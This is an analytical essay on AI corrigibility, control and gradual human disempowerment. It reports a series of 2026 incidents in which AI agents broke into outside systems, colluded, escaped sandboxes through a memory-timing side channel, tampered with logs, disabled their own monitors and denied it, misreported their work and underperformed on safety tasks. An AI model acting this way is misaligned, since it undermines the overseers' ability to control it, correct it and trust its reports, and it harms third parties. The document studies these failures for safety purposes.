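Under Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, a system that is switched off receives the score it could have expected had nobody pressed the off button, so it has no reason to prevent the press. Soares and colleagues showed that this can give the system a reason to get itself switched off whenever it has bad luck. Suppose a system will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the system receives 10 however the coin lands.

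An indifferent system also fails the fourth condition. If it writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, it won't go to even slight trouble to make the machines obey the stop button, because it loses nothing if they don't.

Programmers could instead rank obedience above every other goal. But a system that put protecting its off-switch before everything else might spend the company's money repeatedly checking that the switch worked. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known solution met all their conditions. Researchers have since proved that certain mathematically defined agents meet versions of those conditions within stated limits. Those proofs don't apply directly to language models, whose goals nobody has written as a formula.

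Developers of language models have taken a more direct approach by training the models to value deference. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic doesn't want that priority to depend on a model's doubts about its own judgement, so the calculation in the off-switch game would not weaken it. It is difficult to know whether training has instilled the value and whether a model will still act on it during a hard task.

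Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, thinks no approach will fully succeed, because people cannot completely control advanced AI. He deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and considers anything less than complete safety insufficient. A company could reasonably accept less than complete safety from a purchasing system, as it does from its employees.

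### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of how well several OpenAI models could break into software. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

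OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, had earlier asked Narayanan about "CEOs on paper". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

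Most of the trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

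Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records, so an agent that falsifies them for any reason makes itself harder to correct.

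At the end of July, after finding that it had mistakenly left test systems connected to the internet, Anthropic disclosed three cases. It had disclosed a fourth by September. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, summarises them. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task, then entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information.

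In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in its tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

OpenAI has published further cases since September. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one from June in which an agent found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and used the wallet to buy something it needed for its task. The agent had considered whether it had permission and decided it could use the details because they were public and the money was probably abandoned. OpenAI discovered this only in September.

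Two cases from October are more directly about corrigibility. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app and that the agent then switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

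The most recent cases are harder to classify. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions. The same month, its researchers found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, it completed about 10 percent of the hidden requirements in those tasks, compared with 16 percent in matching tasks presented as capabilities work. The researchers had no evidence that this was strategic. One of them suggested that the model finds such tasks suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

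### Engineering failure or the end of the tool

Much of this looks like ordinary engineering failure. OpenAI ran the July test with reduced safeguards, set impossible tasks and gave the agents no good way to quit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the security response on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. Knight Capital also failed to act on warning emails. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a lawsuit by California's attorney general similarly faults the company, alleging 80 cases of "loss of control" and blaming a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

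Training may also explain the behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argued in a September essay that OpenAI had probably rewarded cheating without knowing it. If a scoring program misses a cheat, it gives the usual reward, and training makes the same trick more likely next time. If he is right, better scoring would remove much of the problem.

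Others take comfort in the agents' motives, but these aren't very reassuring, because the argument about the coffee robot doesn't depend on malice. According to that argument, a system trying hard enough to finish its task will treat limits as obstacles. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A reader commenting on one investigator's essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, which is probably true.

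In the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares gave, models mostly pursued goals that people had set, though by surprising means. In July, however, some agents set aside their assigned tasks to work for what they called the "swarm", and others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests but might help the other agents. Nobody at OpenAI had given them that objective. By this report's definitions, those agents met half the test for an independent decision-maker, because they had replaced the purpose that people set.

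The agents didn't meet the other half, because people could still overrule them. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. An earlier correction had failed. OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents were using to communicate, but on the same day agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. The company hadn't yet understood what it was correcting, so that attempt was a poor test of whether it could have controlled them.

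The July attack casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control without alignment doesn't seem especially hard. OpenAI had used technical barriers, not just instructions, to keep the agents off the internet, and the agents found flaws in those barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the barriers were poor and that a company doing less dangerous work would give its agents far less chance to look for flaws. But an agent that searches for weaknesses needs much stronger limits than a trading program does.

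Whether the repairs last is a better test of which reading is right than the number of incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. That rise can't settle the question, because people were also using more agents and reporting on them more eagerly. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. If better scoring and an easy way to abandon a task make such cases rare even as models improve, they were engineering faults. If each repair is followed by a new way round it, developers will have much less reason to expect their systems to remain tools.

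### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio would rather not build such agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system would answer with probabilities instead of confident claims. It would have no goals in the world that switching it off could frustrate.

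A Scientist AI resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that best serves an aim, which is how Armstrong's planner comes to recommend itself. A Scientist AI would instead estimate what is true, and its training would not reward it for what people did with the answer. Users could still recreate the problem by asking which plan would work best and then following the top-ranked one.

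A Scientist AI could not replace the agents that place orders and negotiate contracts for a company, because it does not act. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using it as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability were too high. People would decide what counted as harm and how much risk to accept. The agent's willingness to defer would then matter less, which avoids the weakness that the off-switch game exposes.

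Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in funding. He planned to start with open-source models and show that the method worked before seeking money for a larger version. He accepts that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep pace with companies that spend far more on building agents, or persuade them to build the guardrail themselves.

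## Whether competition preserves human control or erodes it

LawZero has to keep up with companies that spend far more on building agents than it can spend on checking them. Any company that keeps people in charge of its AI could also struggle to keep up with competitors that don't. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 by the independent researcher who writes as Gwern, is the best-known argument that such companies will lose. Narayanan and Kapoor predict almost the opposite in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

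### Gwern's argument

Gwern uses "tool" in Karnofsky's sense, for a system that only gives answers, and "agent" for one that acts on them. His argument goes like this:

1. An agent works faster and more cheaply than a tool whose answers have to wait for a person.
2. An agent also learns better than a tool, so it becomes more intelligent.
3. Firms that use agents will therefore earn more.
4. Firms that keep people in the process will lose business to them.
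5. So agents will replace tools, unless something other than the market prevents it.

The claim about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one step of a process, the steps they haven't improved take up a growing share of the total time. Suppose an AI needs 90 minutes to prepare an order and a manager needs 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the manager would make the process about 11 percent faster. If a later model prepares the order in one minute, removing her would make it 11 times as fast. Her employer then has much more to gain by removing her, even though she works as fast as before.

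Gwern's clearest example is "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people now mostly prepare the program's openings. He makes a similar point about airline pilots, since human error now causes most accidents. The pilot example is weaker evidence because accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved.

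Gwern argues that agents learn better than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, though he admits this assumes it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Recordings of random movements might never include a robot arm gripping something successfully, which takes a long series of precise movements. The arm can improve by trying movements and learning from the results. AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

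But AlphaGo did that experimenting in training, where it needed authority over only a simulated board. A company can buy a model that learned by trial and error and then give it a small budget and a narrow job. The claim about learning is therefore a good reason for developers to train agents, but a much weaker reason for companies to give them power. It still gives companies some reason to do so, because a pricing system allowed to test unusual prices will learn more about customers than one that isn't.

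Gwern's argument also applies to only some kinds of human control. If he is right, firms will stop having people approve each action, as Narayanan and Kapoor also expect, but they may still set goals, enforce limits and keep the ability to switch the system off. A computer can check a spending limit in a fraction of a millisecond, so Amdahl's law gives firms no reason to remove it. Knight Capital, which Gwern cites, did trade too fast to have many people in the process, but an automatic limit on its router would barely have slowed it. The controls most at risk are those that cost money all year, such as audits and staff who could run the company without the AI.

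Gwern accepts that law and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, agrees with Gwern and finds it implausible that people will collectively stop short of building full agents.

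### How much growth is at stake

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how strong that pressure might be by comparing two imaginary economies. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can add more agents by buying more computing power.

In Tool World, output is

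*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65,

where *K* is the stock of buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. In Agent World, *L* becomes *L* + *ωN*, where *N* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is how many people's work each one does. Technology improves through research in both worlds, but each advance takes more research than the one before. AI in Tool World makes human researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive, while in Agent World the agents do research themselves.

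Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. For example, one agent might do the work of one to ten people, and society might invest between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output in computing hardware.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
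| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. In Sytsma's main results, its output in 2045 was 3.6 times Tool World's, though he also describes it as about three times and as nearly four times. These ratios are averages, raised by a few runs with explosive growth. The typical advantage is much smaller. At the median gap, an economy growing by 4.6 percent a year instead of 2 percent would be about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

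Much of this follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. The number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World, which is why he calls the result unsurprising. He also assumes that an agent is never less productive than an average worker, that the transition costs nothing, and that developers have made the agents safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to make badly controlled AI unprofitable, but those errors can't occur in Sytsma's model, so it can't test their prediction. He offers his figures as an upper bound on what agents could add, not as a forecast.

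The gap measures how much growth would be lost by banning AI from working independently, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose. It doesn't measure the effect of human control, because an agent that people direct and can stop also belongs in Sytsma's Agent World. Such an agent is still a tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, though not in Gwern's. Sytsma's equations don't include whether anyone can stop the agents, so in his model an economy that kept firm limits on them would grow just as fast unless the limits were themselves expensive.

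One of Sytsma's results does suggest that caution could be hard to sustain. By 2045, economies in which agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers pull far ahead, while those with 10 to 50 percent gain little. A government that moved halfway would see few of the benefits and have a strong incentive to keep going. Sytsma also estimates that bringing Agent World forward by one year would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. Giving it up until 2045 would make sense only if the benefits of waiting that he leaves out, such as safety and stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. That is a lot to give up to avoid ordinary accidents, but perhaps not to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe.

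### When control pays for itself

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI carry out larger and larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the added risk of harmful mistakes to act as a natural check. How well that check works depends on how often the AI errs and who bears the consequences.

Suppose a company's AI pays invoices, and each error costs $2,000. The company can have a person review each payment for $4, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors. If the AI gets a fraction *p* of payments wrong, review saves

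*p* × 0.6 × $2,000

per payment. At an error rate of 0.5 percent it saves $6, and the company keeps it. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent, review saves only $2.40 and the company drops it. It stops being worthwhile once the rate falls below about 0.33 percent.

Dropping review at that point is sensible, because review costs more than the errors it prevents. But the commercial case for supervision weakens with each improvement in the AI, and it is weaker still if reviewers are careless. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught the same share of errors, review would save only $1.36 even at the higher error rate.

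Now suppose the company bears only half of each loss, and suppliers who don't get paid bear the rest. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, review costs $4 but saves the company only $3, so the company drops it, even though it would save the company and its suppliers $6 in total.

| Error rate | Share of loss the company bears | Saving to the company | Saving to everyone | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
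| 0.5% | All | $6.00 | $6.00 | Keeps review |
| 0.2% | All | $2.40 | $2.40 | Drops review, at no cost to society |
| 0.5% | Half | $3.00 | $6.00 | Drops review, though society gained from it |

Rare disasters make the difference larger. At the earlier error rate of 0.2 percent, with the company bearing all its losses, if one payment in a million also does $10 million of damage and reviewers catch 60 percent of these as well, review saves another $6 per payment, or $8.40 in total. But a company with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than $1 million. The extra protection is worth only 60 cents per payment to it, which brings its total to $3, so it drops review. It may not even know about the danger, because at 100,000 payments a year it could easily go five years without such a disaster.

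Automatic checks are easier to justify financially. A check that cost a cent per payment and caught the same 60 percent of ordinary errors would pay for itself until the AI made fewer than one error in 120,000 payments. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to keep cheap automatic limits long after they have stopped paying people to review everything. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of control, so market incentives partly support their position.

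### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, published a lot about its safety and became the leader in the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was one cause of these differences in success. They thought it was too early to tell how much Tesla's aggressive approach would hurt the company.

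Events since the essay appeared in April 2025 mostly support it. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026. However, Waymo had recalled its software two months earlier because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses in Austin, so even a company that leads on safety may not be the first to find its own mistakes.

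It is less clear that the market was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played "a small but helpful role", but they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, before customers had much chance to abandon the company. Four companies are also a very small sample, and Waymo had a rich parent that could afford to wait. The case is good evidence that safety is a commercial advantage when a regulator can take a dangerous product off the road, but it doesn't show what competition would have done alone.

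Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. AI programs choose what people see in their feeds, and critics blame these programs for many social harms. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces were arguably insufficient and that regulators acted slowly. They say the contrast with cars is partly because harm from cars is easier to trace. Investigators can usually work out whether a car's software caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about what feeds do to their users.

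In March 2026, courts began to hold social media companies liable for harm to young users. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million over child safety. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed them for harming her mental health. Together, the awards are less than Meta's average daily revenue, but thousands of similar claims are pending. The total could become large enough to change how companies design their feeds, though by then they will have profited from the current designs for many years.

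A company run mostly by AI would make both visible and hidden errors. If its agent deletes a customer's data or pays the wrong supplier, someone will notice and complain. If its hiring system turns away good candidates, or its pricing system slowly learns to exploit people who don't shop around, those people may never find out. Competition gives the company a reason to fix the visible errors, but it can even reward the hidden ones.

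### Liability, insurance and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to cut corners on safety are common, and give garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as examples. Companies in these races could leave other people to bear the cost of poor safety, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear it themselves. In the invoice example, a law that made the company pay suppliers for their full loss would raise the amount it saves through review from $3 to $6, and the company would keep review without being ordered to.

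Europe is moving partly in this direction. EU law will treat software, including AI, as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026, so people harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the developer was negligent. The law covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not a supplier's lost business, so it wouldn't help in the invoice example.

Liability also does little when the company is too small to pay for the damage. A state can respond by requiring insurance. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, the company's AI causes an average loss of $10 per payment without review and $4 with it. If the insurer can verify the review, it can charge $6 less per payment, which more than covers the review's $4 cost. Otherwise it has to charge the same either way, and the company saves $4 by skipping the review. Insurance therefore protects the public much better when the insurer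 also inspects. Hartford Steam Boiler, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, insured boilers against explosions and sent engineers to examine them.

AI is harder to insure than boilers because so many companies use the same few models. Boilers rarely explode at the same time, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. An exclusion makes the insured company bear the loss itself, which gives a rich company a reason to be careful but leaves victims uncompensated if the company is too poor to pay.

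Where nobody can trace the harm or the company can't pay for it, regulators can require the control. A rule that every company must review payments adds $4 to everyone's costs, so no company gains an advantage by skipping it. Such a rule can preserve control that competition would otherwise remove, but it can also outlast its usefulness. If better AI cut the error rate to 0.2 percent and no one outside the company bore any of the loss, the same rule would waste $1.60 on every payment. A rule that set a safety standard and let companies choose how to meet it would avoid some of that waste, but inspectors would find it harder to enforce.

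A country might still fear that strict rules would make it lose business to its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fear is overdone for accidents, because a country that allows careless use will suffer most of the harm itself. They compare AI in this respect to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. The comparison works for AI in hospitals and cars, but less well for agents that act over the internet, because they can do damage in any country they can reach.

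### What the AI companies did in 2026

The companies that build the most capable models feel this competition more directly than most of their customers. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for developing dangerous models. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is what we would expect from Gwern's argument, since a company that pauses alone loses ground and may not make anyone safer if less careful competitors carry on.

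OpenAI, by contrast, paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't ensure enough control, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again, this time of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

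OpenAI used the second pause to have AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that had given models limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* adds that agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the faults it found and now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research have since found several more vulnerabilities.

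In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone beyond its authorised tasks in tests and had sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

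OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, only days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI priced it 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra. It also set stricter limits on help with cybersecurity and admitted that they hinder some legitimate research, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Before expanding its internal use of the model, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors what models are doing and can stop them.

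The new model has a fault that resembles one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions. Because OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still report its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra.

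OpenAI's conduct counts against the simplest version of Gwern's argument, because it gave up training time and a planned launch while Anthropic was competing hard for the same customers. It had commercial reasons to do so, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can wreck a customer's files. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Customers will find it much harder to notice when an agent's report leaves out an obstacle, and OpenAI released a model that does this more often than its predecessor. This is roughly what we would expect from the invoice example, though a single release is weak evidence.

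The pauses were also short. OpenAI lost a few weeks and remained among the leading developers, so it never had to choose between control and staying competitive. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, both called for the industry to slow down. They may have wanted rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but they would have had less reason to call for a slowdown if they believed the market rewarded caution.

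## How people could keep command of resources

People could lose control of the economy as a whole even if competition never led anyone to remove an AI system's off-switch. Each system might follow its owner's instructions while more and more land, energy and computing power went to things that hardly anybody wanted.

People command resources if the economy produces something different when they want something different, and if they can withdraw resources from uses they reject. Suppose most people in a country decide they want more hospitals and fewer data centres. If the country has made that change ten years later, its people command its resources, even if AI chose the sites, hired the builders and ordered the steel. They lack that command if nothing has changed, however rich they are. The test is the same whether companies compete to build the hospitals or an AI planner assigns the work.

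People have three ways to change how resources are used. They can spend their income differently. Patients who pay for scans, for example, give somebody a reason to buy a scanner. They can use what they own, for instance by refusing to sell land to a data centre company. They can also vote for a government that taxes data centres or builds hospitals itself. These ways depend on one another. Most people get their spending money from wages, property is worth little unless courts protect it, and governments collect much of their tax from people who work.

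A loss of command is most serious when people can't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Disempowered people might still be numerous and prosperous, and might keep formal authority long after losing real influence.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

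Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose command of resources without any AI seizing power. By gradual disempowerment they mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
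2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failure in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to change the law.
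6. If all the systems drift together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at about 70 percent of GDP and labour's share of GDP at about 60 percent. So people buy most of what the economy produces, and they can afford to mainly because somebody needs their work. A person who wants coffee can rely on farmers, shippers and baristas to supply it, though none of them cares about that person in particular. If AI did all this work more cheaply, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and coffee drinkers would need some other income.

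These figures show what people depend on now, but they don't measure control. Consumer spending could stay at 70 percent of GDP if dividends or benefits replaced wages. Labour's share is also less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A narrower official measure, covering American nonfarm businesses, fell to about 54 percent in 2025, its lowest since 1947. Most of that decline came before generative AI.

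Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Automating the police, for example, could remove the chance that officers refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue and has less need to answer to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their reasons to care what citizens want. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Saudi Arabia is a better warning than that claim suggests, because most of its citizens live comfortably but have very little say in how the state uses its oil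 money.

Timing seems to matter. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the revenue. This supports the case for passing tax laws early, although one example isn't enough to prove it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich, and may get richer, while AI directs a growing share of the economy. Rising GDP could hide this change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar "Hollow Economy", in which AI agents use real resources to meet measurable targets without delivering what people wanted. Having AI check the results may not help, because a checker with the same blind spots will approve the same mistakes.

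In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment stays almost free.

People can direct a smaller share of an economy and still direct more resources in total. If an economy grows tenfold and people go from directing all of it to directing half, they direct five times as much as before. But they can no longer withdraw resources from the other half, which matters a great deal if that half is being used to buy up farmland or is polluting the air.

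The state could tax AI and give people the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state more economic power over its citizens just as it stopped needing them. In a mild example of such dependence, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. When oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans had jobs and could still vote him out, but people who lived entirely on such a dividend would depend much more on their vote to protect it.

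In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He expects that people's anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity".

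Hollywood's screenwriters resisted this way in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the strike worked because the studios couldn't make their shows without writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest while AI still needs a lot of human help. It is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, and to think that people who mean to resist should do so early.

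### Owners who no longer work

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could disappear but argues that people would still hold economic power. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could let AI invest for them unsupervised, so competition would give them no reason to let AI own anything. Even if AI did earn wages, companies could copy it so cheaply that its pay would fall to the cost of running it. If its pay stayed high, governments could tax away more than half of it.

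Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand over control to an AI that reliably served them. In the hospital example, likewise, AI makes every decision and people still get what they want. He thinks well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely to disempower all humans than a few people are to take extreme power or misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe.

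Davidson's objection depends on property rights holding. People who lose their savings today can usually still work, but people who lived only on investments would have no other income if the state seized those investments or stopped protecting them. Owning the right things is also difficult when an economy changes fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The owners Davidson describes would have AI to find better investments, but they might not be allowed to buy them. While OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, most savers had no direct way to buy their shares.

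An owner can also lose control of resources while keeping legal title to them. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. But the monarchy's loss of power was openly contested. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, so the example also supports Jedlička's expectation of conflict.

Davidson's answer on culture is weaker. He expects that people with money will buy films, news and companionship that are good for them, and that others will copy those who visibly do well. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. An economy could then seem to respond to people's wishes only because AI had persuaded them to want what the economy was already producing.

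### Copying the AI's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had earlier given a more general reason to think that owners could keep up. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. If people form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much as the AI does, so people would keep roughly 99 percent.

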